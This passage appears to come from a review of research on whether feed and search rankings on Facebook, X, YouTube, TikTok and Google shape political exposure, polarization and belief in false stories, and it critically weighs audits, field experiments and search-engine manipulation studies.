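González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using aggregated data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. They compared the political news users could have seen, the news they saw after ranking, and the news they engaged with. The news available to conservatives and liberals already differed considerably, and the gap widened at each step. The pattern was asymmetric, since a substantial group of sources had an almost entirely conservative audience.

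The widening after ranking fits Pariser's prediction, but it doesn't show how much ranking contributed. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, on the website of Bakshy's co-author Solomon Messing, argues that the 2020 data show no meaningful filter bubble, citing an experiment from the same project in which ranked feeds contained less political content from like-minded sources than chronological feeds did. The baseline matters here too, because González-Bailón and colleagues compared the ranked feed with everything available, while the experiment compared it with the newest posts. The ranked feed could also have had less like-minded political content because it had less political content overall.

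The 2024 audits fit the filter bubble even less well. A filter bubble should show users more posts from their own side, and Ye and colleagues found something like this on X. But Morosini and colleagues found more right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning users, and on TikTok the Democratic accounts saw more content from their opponents than the Republican accounts did. Pariser's idea doesn't describe a feed that leans the same way for everyone, though such a feed may still be a problem.

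### Bots that stop choosing

A stronger version of the claim, made about YouTube, was that its recommendations led viewers step by step towards extreme videos. Early audits followed chains of recommendations and found some that led towards such videos. But people don't necessarily follow the chains that a bot can, and those who watch extreme videos may have gone looking for them.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to separate the effect of viewers' own choices from the effect of YouTube's recommendations. They used the viewing histories of 125 people, choosing far more heavy viewers of far-right videos than a random sample would contain. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, giving YouTube the same data on all four.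 One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one always took the top recommendation beside the video, one picked at random from that list, and one picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had watched. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist videos and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. An additional test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

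In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching videos from a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 of these, far-right videos had almost vanished from the recommendations beside the player, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was pulling the typical viewer towards extremes in 2023. They are weaker evidence about how anyone became a heavy far-right viewer, because the real viewing histories presumably included videos that YouTube had recommended earlier. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and claimed to have cut the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. Researchers outside the company can't now rerun the older algorithm.

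Newer work suggests that short-video feeds can quickly move away from politics. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a large study of YouTube Shorts in which recommendations rapidly moved from the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election to entertainment and other non-political subjects. It also cites work on TikTok that found a drift towards far-right videos, so the pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

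### When the owner changes the feed

Audits usually can't show whether a feed's lean comes from users' behaviour, a side effect of the ranking or an instruction. For some changes, there is other evidence of an instruction.

In February 2021 Facebook began testing feeds with less political content. In February 2024 Meta said that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political posts from accounts users didn't follow, unless they asked for them. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said that political content would return to Facebook, Instagram and Threads because users had begun to want it again. Critics pointed out that Trump was about to take office. Meta announced these changes, so its decisions are documented, but the political motive is inferred from the timing. The Facebook data from 2020 predate all of these changes.

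At X the evidence is more mixed. Elon Musk has said publicly that the feed gives priority to verified accounts, which users can pay for. The claim that he had his own posts boosted rests on reporting, including a February 2023 report by the newsletter Platformer that engineers had multiplied the scores of his tweets by 1,000 after his tweet about the Super Bowl drew far fewer views than one by President Biden. Musk denied that his tweets had received more than normal exposure. The code that Twitter published the next month included a label for Musk's tweets, which the company said it used only for measurement.

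A 2024 working paper by Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that engagement with Musk's posts jumped in mid-July of that year compared with other prominent accounts. They suggested that a change to the algorithm caused the jump. But Musk endorsed Trump at the same time, on the day a gunman shot at Trump, and many people would have given Musk more attention however the algorithm ranked his posts.

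Researchers who compare test accounts with each other can miss a boost that applies to every user. Ye and colleagues found that their left-leaning accounts saw much less of Musk than their balanced accounts did. This doesn't rule out special treatment, because if X had boosted his posts for everyone, both groups would have seen more of him. A chronological feed would make a better comparison, provided that somebody had been recording both feeds before the change.

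## Do feed algorithms change political attitudes?

A feed can favor one political side for every user without changing their politics, because people may scroll past the posts it promotes, disbelieve them, or already agree with them. Audits with test accounts can't show whether a feed changes attitudes, because the accounts have no opinions. The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign real users to different feeds and survey them afterwards. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so the feed is the most likely reason for any clear difference in their answers.

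The surveys measure opinions about policies, candidates and events, as well as affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the opposing party. Researchers often measure this dislike with a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A feed could change either the opinions or the dislike without changing the other. For example, someone may come to want tougher immigration rules without liking Democrats any less.

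### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, worked with academics on a series of experiments with its users. According to University College Dublin, where one of the project's later critics works, Meta funded the best-known of these studies and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, titled his assessment "Independence by permission".

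Three of the experiments changed the feeds of randomly chosen users for three months. The first, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Its samples contained more than 23,000 Facebook users and more than 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both services. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on their positions on issues, their affective polarization or the other main attitudes in the survey.

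The second experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some Facebook users, again from a sample of about 23,000. *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less of it. Removing reshares also reduced their knowledge of recent news, but did not detectably change their political opinions.

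The third experiment was the most direct test of the filter bubble. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups who shared their politics by about a third. Such content had made up about half of a typical user's feed. Users then saw more content from sources with opposing politics and less uncivil language. The researchers detected no effect on any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

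These were large changes to people's feeds, at a time when politics was hard to avoid. Andrew Guess discussed the results on a Niskanen Center podcast, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, whose summary concluded that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". Budak, Nyhan and colleagues came to a similar view in a review of research on online misinformation. They argued that people are wrong to think that algorithms are largely responsible for exposure to false and inflammatory content, or that social media is a primary cause of polarization. They wrote that most people see little of this content, and those who see a lot tend to look for it.

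### The emergency measures

Facebook was changing its ranking while the experiments ran. Fearing unrest over the election result, it had prepared what staff called "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of viral posts and moderate inflammatory ones more heavily. Facebook made 63 such changes to the news feed in 2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, and the public still doesn't know the exact timing or effects of most.

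Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these emergency measures affected the chronological-feed experiment. They showed that the measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the control group was using. Suppose that 5 posts in 1,000 are normally false in the ranked feed and 4 in the chronological one. If the measures cut the first figure to 3, the experiment will show that ranking reduces exposure to falsehoods, although it normally does the opposite. Bagchi and colleagues thought readers of the original paper might draw that mistaken conclusion.

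The journal *Science* published the critique with an editorial and a reply from the original researchers, Courthouse News reported. The editorial accepted that Meta's efforts to calm its platforms may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The critique is strongest on exposure to misinformation, which is what its data cover, and weaker against the result on attitudes. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but the control group had the ranked feed of late 2020, not the usual one. Meta had deliberately made that feed calmer, which may have made it less polarizing, so switching it off may have had less effect. This is a good reason not to apply the result to other years, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary Facebook feed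 would have changed people's attitudes. The other two experiments give no sign that it would.

### Switching X's algorithm on

The Meta experiments started with people who already had a ranked feed and changed it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. They didn't need the company's help, because X lets users choose between the two. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who finished the study all used X at least several times a month.

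Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the default ranked feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The study therefore consisted of two experiments. About 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and roughly half of them switched to the ranked feed. About 3,760 started on the ranked feed, and roughly half of them switched to the chronological feed. The table compares each group of switchers with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The units are standard deviations, and positive numbers for opinions mean more conservative opinions.

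| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| All opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

Every effect of switching on is statistically significant except the one on partisanship and affective polarization. No effect of switching off is.

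Among people who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shares without a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, were 40.9% and 33.4% respectively. People who switched were also more likely to prioritise inflation, immigration and crime, which Republicans tend to consider important. Yet they were no more likely to call themselves Republicans, and their dislike of the other party did not grow. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), from the University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change.

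The effect on opinions is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. For the combined index in the first row, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be as small as a third of the estimate or nearly twice as large. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' opinions hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

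### Why switching it off did nothing

X's ranking appears to push opinions to the right, but turning it off doesn't move them back. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by looking at whom people followed. The ranked feed gives activists more space than the chronological feed does, including activists the user doesn't follow, and gives news organisations much less. A user who likes an activist's post may follow the activist. The activist's posts then appear in her chronological feed too, so she still sees them after she turns the algorithm off.

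The researchers could check part of this because some participants let them see which accounts they followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Those who switched were also more likely to follow political activists, and conservative activists accounted for the entire difference. The researchers then worked out what each person's chronological feed would now contain, and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the feeds of those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm.

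A separate experiment, reported in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), supports the idea that following someone on social media can change a person's views. During the 2024 US election campaign, it used paid quizzes to encourage young Americans to follow political video creators. Those who followed progressive creators became more politically engaged, and their policy attitudes moved to the left. A comparison group followed creators who almost never discussed politics, which helps separate the effect of the political videos from that of spending more time on social media. If following accounts can move people left or right, the direction of the effect on X depended on which accounts the algorithm was promoting in 2023.

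The averages in the X study also fit the idea that the algorithm changes people's attitudes within weeks and that the changes then last. People who had long used the ranked feed gave much the same answers as those who had just switched to it. For instance, about 40 to 41% of each group lacked a positive view of Zelensky, and 22 to 23% thought the Trump investigations unacceptable.

But the two groups had chosen their feeds before the study began. Users of the chronological feed were older, more often white and more educated, and they used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off remained. They couldn't reweight for personality. People who turn off an algorithm may care more about controlling what they see, and they may respond differently when paid to turn it back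 on.

Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off, so the researchers infer from two different groups of people that the effect persists. The new follows also look too few to explain the whole shift. About 4 people in 100 started following conservative accounts, while 5 to 7 in 100 gave a different answer about Trump or Zelensky. The posts people saw in the ranked feed probably caused some of the shift, and the accounts they followed may better explain why the effect would last.

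Four outside experts commented on the research in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). All of them thought it rigorous, and their reservations were mostly about how widely its findings apply. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, pointed out that seven weeks can't show the effect of years of exposure and that other networks may influence people differently. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist, added that X's algorithm keeps changing and that the study doesn't show how it would affect someone new to the platform. Belén Laspra, a philosopher, saw evidence of gradual influence on particular attitudes but not of mass manipulation.

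Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist, argued that the effect seems to come from amplifying engaging posts, which happened to be conservative in that setting, and not from direct ideological persuasion. This plausibly explains why the algorithm favoured those posts, but it matters less to the result than he suggests, because users' opinions moved whether or not anyone intended it. His explanation also implies that the same system might push opinions to the left in another country or year.

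### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things in the feed at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of changing only users' exposure to hostile political posts. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X, all Democrats or Republicans, who installed a browser extension. Whenever a participant opened the For You feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model scored the political ones for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence or undemocratic practices, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and about one post in ten did.

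The experiment lasted ten days, with the first three used only for measurement. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91%. For another group, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised the number they saw by 23%. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept X's ranking.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Short surveys inside the feed also showed that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, by up to five points on a 100-point scale, but the researchers found no such difference afterwards. The journal version, *Reranking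 partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), summarises the effect as about two points on the thermometer.

Since 74% of participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X, they probably weren't trying to give the answers the researchers wanted. But the effects are small and uncertain. The confidence interval for the group with fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect might be close to zero. Oddly, adding a few hostile posts worsened attitudes as much as removing nearly all such posts improved them. New hostile posts may have an especially strong effect, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

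Piccardi and colleagues note that two degrees is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party have cooled in three years. This comparison makes the effect sound lasting, but they didn't survey participants again weeks later to check. The participants had also agreed to use X every day in a web browser, and at least 5% of their feeds had to be about politics or social issues. Most importantly, the researchers tested the effect of hostile posts, not of X's algorithm. They think ranking by engagement probably amplifies hostile posts, because political posts get more engagement than others. But in their data, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones.

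### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was the largest of these independent experiments. From September 2024 to February 2025, it used a browser extension to test feed rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously, with 9,386 American users. Some users kept the platforms' own ranking, and the rest got one of five alternatives that promoted content the researchers considered constructive, such as compassionate posts or reliable news.

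Across the five alternatives combined, affective polarization was 0.027 standard deviations lower than in the control group. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The estimated effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant separately. One of these two alternatives promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from 95 credible outlets.

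The researchers found no effect on empathy towards opponents, support for partisan violence, wellbeing or knowledge of the news. Survey responses fell from 5,700 before the election to 3,739 in the last survey, in January. The researchers checked whether particular groups had dropped out more than others and found no sign of it.

Six months of treatment had no larger effect than seven days. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts more thoroughly and gave people a reason to use X every day in the browser where the extension worked. Stray and colleagues couldn't change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use happens, so their participants presumably still saw plenty of posts ranked in the ordinary way.

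### Recommended videos

Experiments on YouTube's recommendations have mostly measured what people watch. The main test of their effect on attitudes is *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), for which Naijia Liu and colleagues built a video platform that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, some participants got recommendations that leaned heavily to one side of a policy question, and others got a balanced mix. The slanted recommendations had little consistent effect on people's policy attitudes.

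The researchers controlled the recommendations completely, which no one outside YouTube can do on the real site, but their participants weren't watching under normal conditions. Someone who knows she is in a study and watches a few videos in one sitting is different from someone who has watched the same presenter every evening for two years. Stray and colleagues consider experiments on simulated platforms inconclusive for this sort of reason. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their test was short, but argued that the burden of proof is now on people who claim that algorithms polarize viewers. That seems fair for effects within a single session.

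### Taking an algorithm away

The Meta experiments and the second half of the X experiment both took a ranked feed away from people who were used to it, and neither detected a change in attitudes. By 2020, most Facebook users had spent years with a ranked feed that suggested friends, groups and pages. The connections they made through those suggestions remained when the researchers switched the ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues therefore think we can learn little from the Meta result about how the algorithm affected people when they first encountered it.

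They also point to experiments that paid people to leave a platform altogether, which does remove the accounts a person follows. In one, Americans who deactivated Facebook for some weeks in 2018 became less polarized. In another, leaving the platform before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump slightly, but the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, because people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts, the news and a way to pass the time.

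No one has repeated the switching-on experiment on Facebook, and it would now be hard to find many users who have never had a ranked feed. Until someone repeats it on another platform, the main evidence that switching a ranked feed on and switching it off have different effects comes from about 1,200 users of X.

### How small an effect could they see?

Even if a feed does nothing, two groups of people will differ slightly by chance. A study with n people in each of two groups can expect to detect a real difference four times out of five only if it is at least about

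2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. With 600 people in each group, roughly the number who did and didn't switch X's algorithm on, the formula gives 0.16. With 12,000, roughly the number in each Facebook group, it gives 0.04. Researchers can do better if they also know how people answered before the experiment, and they do worse if they have to weight the answers to represent all users.

The published confidence interval for opinions on X implies a detection threshold of about 0.12, the same size as the effect. For the participants who saw fewer hostile posts, the implied threshold is 2.8 degrees, larger than the effect of 2.11. When a study is barely large enough to detect an effect, or slightly too small, it tends to detect one mainly when chance has pushed the estimate up. Both effects may therefore be real but smaller than the published figures.

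The Facebook experiments were big enough to show that large effects are unlikely, but Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 or more. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027. If changing Facebook's feed in 2020 had reduced polarization by that much, the experiment might well not have detected it. The finding of no detectable effect in 2020 therefore doesn't contradict the finding of a very small effect in 2024.

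### Different feeds, different years

The experiments also differed in what they changed. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people more political content but less uncivil language. If some of these changes improve people's feelings towards the other party and others worsen them, the effects could nearly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this by changing only the hostile posts, which may be why they found an effect on affective polarization when neither Meta's project nor Gauthier and colleagues did.

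Politics also takes up much more of X than of Facebook. According to Gauthier and colleagues, about half of the posts in their participants' ranked feeds were political, whereas political information and news made up only a small part of what Americans saw on Facebook in 2020. People who see little political content have less to be persuaded by, however their feed is ranked.

The year of an experiment may matter as much as the platform. The X experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump, with a ranking model that X has since replaced. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would have reduced users' engagement on average but increased it in about a third of the months. These estimates are of engagement, not attitudes, but if the effect on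 engagement changes direction from month to month, the results of a seven-week experiment may partly reflect when it was run.

No experiment covers the years over which people usually form their politics. Theo Serlin, a lecturer in political economy, said in Straight Arrow News' *Social media like X changes your politics* that people who were using Twitter before Musk bought it later became more conservative relative to people who weren't. His research covers a longer period than the experiments, but it doesn't look at the algorithm specifically. People also weren't randomly assigned to use Twitter, and its users differ from other people in many ways that could affect their politics.

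### When everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so the participants' friends, politicians and newspapers went on posting as before. A party that wins attention by insulting its opponents has no reason to stop because one user in ten thousand no longer sees the insults. But if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, the party might post something else. Economists call such knock-on effects "general equilibrium" effects, and Milli and colleagues point out that the experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram couldn't measure them.

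Comparing two groups can't reveal an influence that reaches both. Suppose that ranking by engagement has made politicians angrier over ten years, and that their anger has made all voters feel 5 degrees colder toward the other party, through television and conversation as well as social media. If an experiment then gives half its participants a calmer feed for three months, both groups will already feel 5 degrees colder when it begins, so it could correctly find no difference between them.

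Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking rewards some messages, so the people who post them learn what will spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. Ranking could therefore have weak effects on individual readers and still pose serious risks to the whole system. Stray and colleagues similarly expect their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for all users, partly because people who make content would adapt.

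European parties told Facebook they had turned to harsher attacks, which is some evidence for the argument's premise that producers respond to ranking. The argument is a sound reason to think that experiments on individuals could miss a large effect, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Changing the ranking for everyone might also do less than its designers hope, if parties found new ways to get angry posts past it or took their attacks elsewhere. To measure such effects, a company would have to change the feed for whole regions or countries at different times, including for the politicians and publishers who post there, and then compare what people in each place write and believe.

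## What do search rankings and AI-written answers do to what people read and believe?

Field experiments with feeds have found little or no change in political attitudes, while experiments with search results have reported much larger changes. A larger effect is plausible because people who search want to learn something and may not have a view on it yet. But the most striking results come from search engines that researchers built and deliberately slanted. Those experiments show how much a ranking could change people's opinions, but they don't measure the effect of Google's ranking.

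### A slanted search engine

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein (not the Epstein who studied values on X) and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023) as part of his testimony to the US Senate.

The researchers built a mock search engine that looked much like Google and gave it 30 real web pages about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. They chose that election because few Americans would have an opinion about it. Participants read a short biography of each candidate, said how they would vote, searched for up to 15 minutes, and then said again how they would vote. Everyone could open all 30 pages, but the order differed by group. One group saw the pages that most favoured Gillard first and those that most favoured Abbott last,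 a second group saw the opposite order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

The first three experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each. The number of people who chose the favoured candidate rose by 48%, 63% and 37%. In a fourth experiment, online with 2,100 Americans, it rose by 37.1%. The table shows how Epstein and Robertson calculated the 37.1% figure.

| Group (700 people each) | Votes for the favoured candidate before searching | After searching |
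|---|---|---|
| Gillard's pages first | 317 | 489 |
| Abbott's pages first | 384 | 472 |
| Both groups | 701 | 961 |

The favoured candidates gained 260 votes, or 37.1% of 701. But the two groups contained 1,400 people, so on balance the slant moved about 19 people in 100, not 37. That is still a remarkable result for about five minutes of searching. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, describes the 2015 experiments as shifting the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", which confuses the two measures. Gillard also gained 44 votes in the control group, which explains why the slant towards her seems to have worked better.

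In the online experiment, the researchers disguised the slant by moving one opposing page up to third place, and 91% of participants showed no sign of noticing it. The researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings "bothered" people, because asking about bias might have suggested it to them. They acknowledged that this question probably missed some people who had noticed.

Epstein thinks everyday searches teach people to trust the top result. Most queries have a simple factual answer, such as the name of a state's governor, and the right answer is nearly always at the top. When he put the answers to simple questions in random positions, slanted political results afterwards had less effect on people.

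### Warnings and replications

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election and participants from 39 countries. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. A banner naming the candidate the results favoured cut the rise to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating between pages for each candidate eliminated the effect.

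A warning of this kind requires somebody to rate the pages first, which is manageable for 30 pages and two candidates but much harder for the whole web. An equal-time rule suits a choice between David Cameron and Ed Miliband, but it would have been a poor one for Google searches about whether the Holocaust happened.

The effect extends beyond elections. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method to test opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking, and whether people are born gay. The number of people who took the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. The researchers excluded anyone with strong beliefs on the subject, so the results apply to people who were open to persuasion. They cite 15 papers as full or partial replications of the original finding, but at least eight of these report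 their own team's experiments.

### From the laboratory to an election

The fifth experiment in the 2015 paper came closest to a real election. During India's 2014 national election, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided people who had not yet voted. The rankings favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, all of whom participants knew well. The favoured candidates' votes rose by 10.6%, from 728 to 805. The increase of 77 votes equals fewer than 4 for every 100 participants.

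The researchers also calculated that the rise would be 19.8% without the 56 people who had moved against the ranking. They reasoned that a search company could avoid showing slanted results to such people. But the company would have to identify them in advance, and the researchers identified them only afterwards.

To estimate which elections a search engine could decide, they proposed a formula for a race between two candidates:

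W = i × u × VMP

W is the largest winning margin that the search engine could overturn, i is the share of voters with internet access, u is the share of those who are undecided, and VMP is the percentage rise in votes for the favoured candidate. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and the rise is 25%, W is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2 percentage points. If the rise is 10.6%, the Indian figure, W falls to about 0.85 points. Both estimates assume that every undecided voter online sees the slanted results. If only a quarter of them look up the candidates, the lower estimate falls to about 0.2 points.

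Epstein (2016), in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, went much further, claiming that Google "has already been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper reported that nearly 25% of national elections are won by a margin under 3%, which may be the source of his figure. But a close result isn't evidence that a search engine caused it. That would require showing that Google's results favoured the winner, that enough undecided voters saw them, and that the effect lasted until polling day.

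The experimental conditions made a large effect more likely. Nearly every result on the first page favoured the same candidate. In the British version, participants couldn't change the query. They also answered the second set of questions right after searching, before a rival's advertisement or a conversation at home could change their minds. Epstein and Robertson accepted that the effect might be short-lived but speculated that repeated searches would strengthen it. A later study in the series, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports growing shifts with repeated exposure, but its content also had a consistent slant.

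Epstein reasonably replies that a ranking always puts somebody first, so it could favour a candidate without anyone at Google intending it. He also points out that search results disappear after the user has seen them, so investigators can't later check what undecided voters saw. This is a good argument for recording search results during elections, but it isn't evidence of what those voters saw.

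### What Google shows

Audits give a rough idea of how slanted real results are. *Novelty in News Search* reviews earlier audits and reports that a few news outlets supply a large share of the results in Google's main list and in its news and video sections. Researchers found the same in Germany and the Netherlands. There is also some evidence that Google's results lean modestly to the left. The review describes fears of a filter bubble in search as overstated and cites evidence that search engines can lead people to a wider range of news sources.

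The lean depends partly on how researchers measure an outlet's politics. They commonly score each outlet from −1 to 1 according to whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter share its articles. The New York Times scores −0.26 and the Washington Post −0.23, so a ranking that favours large national newspapers will lean left on this scale even if it takes no account of politics. Outlet scores also can't show whether a page helps a particular candidate, which is what Epstein and Robertson's raters judged. The audits therefore don't settle whether Google favours anyone in an election, but a modest lean in the choice of outlets is a much weaker bias than a first page on which nearly everything supports one candidate.

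Robertson, Epstein's co-author, later studied what Google showed real people. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023), volunteers installed a browser extension that saved copies of their results pages during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. Northeastern University, where several of the researchers worked, gives the sample as 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020. The researchers compared the news Google showed people with the results they clicked and with all the news sites they visited by any route.

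The table shows the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats on the −1 to 1 scale. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), which used slightly different samples.

| News | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Clicked in Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
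| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats much the same outlets. The 2020 gap of 0.037 in their results is close to the difference between the Washington Post and the New York Times, while the gap in all the news they visited is similar to the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. The small differences in Google's results largely reflected people's ages, other characteristics and search queries. In 2020 the average participant saw an unreliable site on fewer than 1% of results pages. Strong Republicans visited more unreliable sites than strong Democrats did, but Google didn't show them more of these sites in its results.

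This is good evidence against a filter bubble in search, with some limits. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and Quartz reports that Robertson considered this a weakness because an outlet can publish both good and bad articles. People's choices may also reflect habits that earlier rankings helped form. Katherine Ognyanova, another of the researchers, said in Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the findings don't let platforms like Google "off the hook".

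The findings also do not test Epstein's concern. If Google favoured one candidate in everybody's results, Republicans and Democrats would still see the same outlets, and the gap in the table's first row would be small.

### Searching to check a false story

Most searches have nothing to do with false news, so an average over all searches may hide problems in the few that involve it. Teachers and fact-checkers often advise people who doubt a story to look it up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They gave Americans popular articles, most two or three days old, and asked whether each was true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their majority view counted as the right answer.

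Two of the experiments compared the answers of people who were asked to search with those of people who weren't. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of judgements that a story was true.

| Experiment | False or misleading stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
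| 2. Same people, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same people, articles 3 to 6 months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same people, new articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Two groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching made people more likely to believe both true and false stories. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a story false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. People see far more true news than false, so searching might still improve their judgement overall, but they are presumably more likely to check stories that look doubtful.

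In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded Google's search results. When people searched about a false story, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which search engines have little reliable material to return. Low-quality sites copy stories that mainstream outlets may ignore, so a search brings up several pages that seem to confirm the original.

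The wording of the query made a great difference. One article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" before it did. More generally, 77% of queries that copied a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site (sometimes the article itself), compared with 21% of other queries. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to copy the headline or address.

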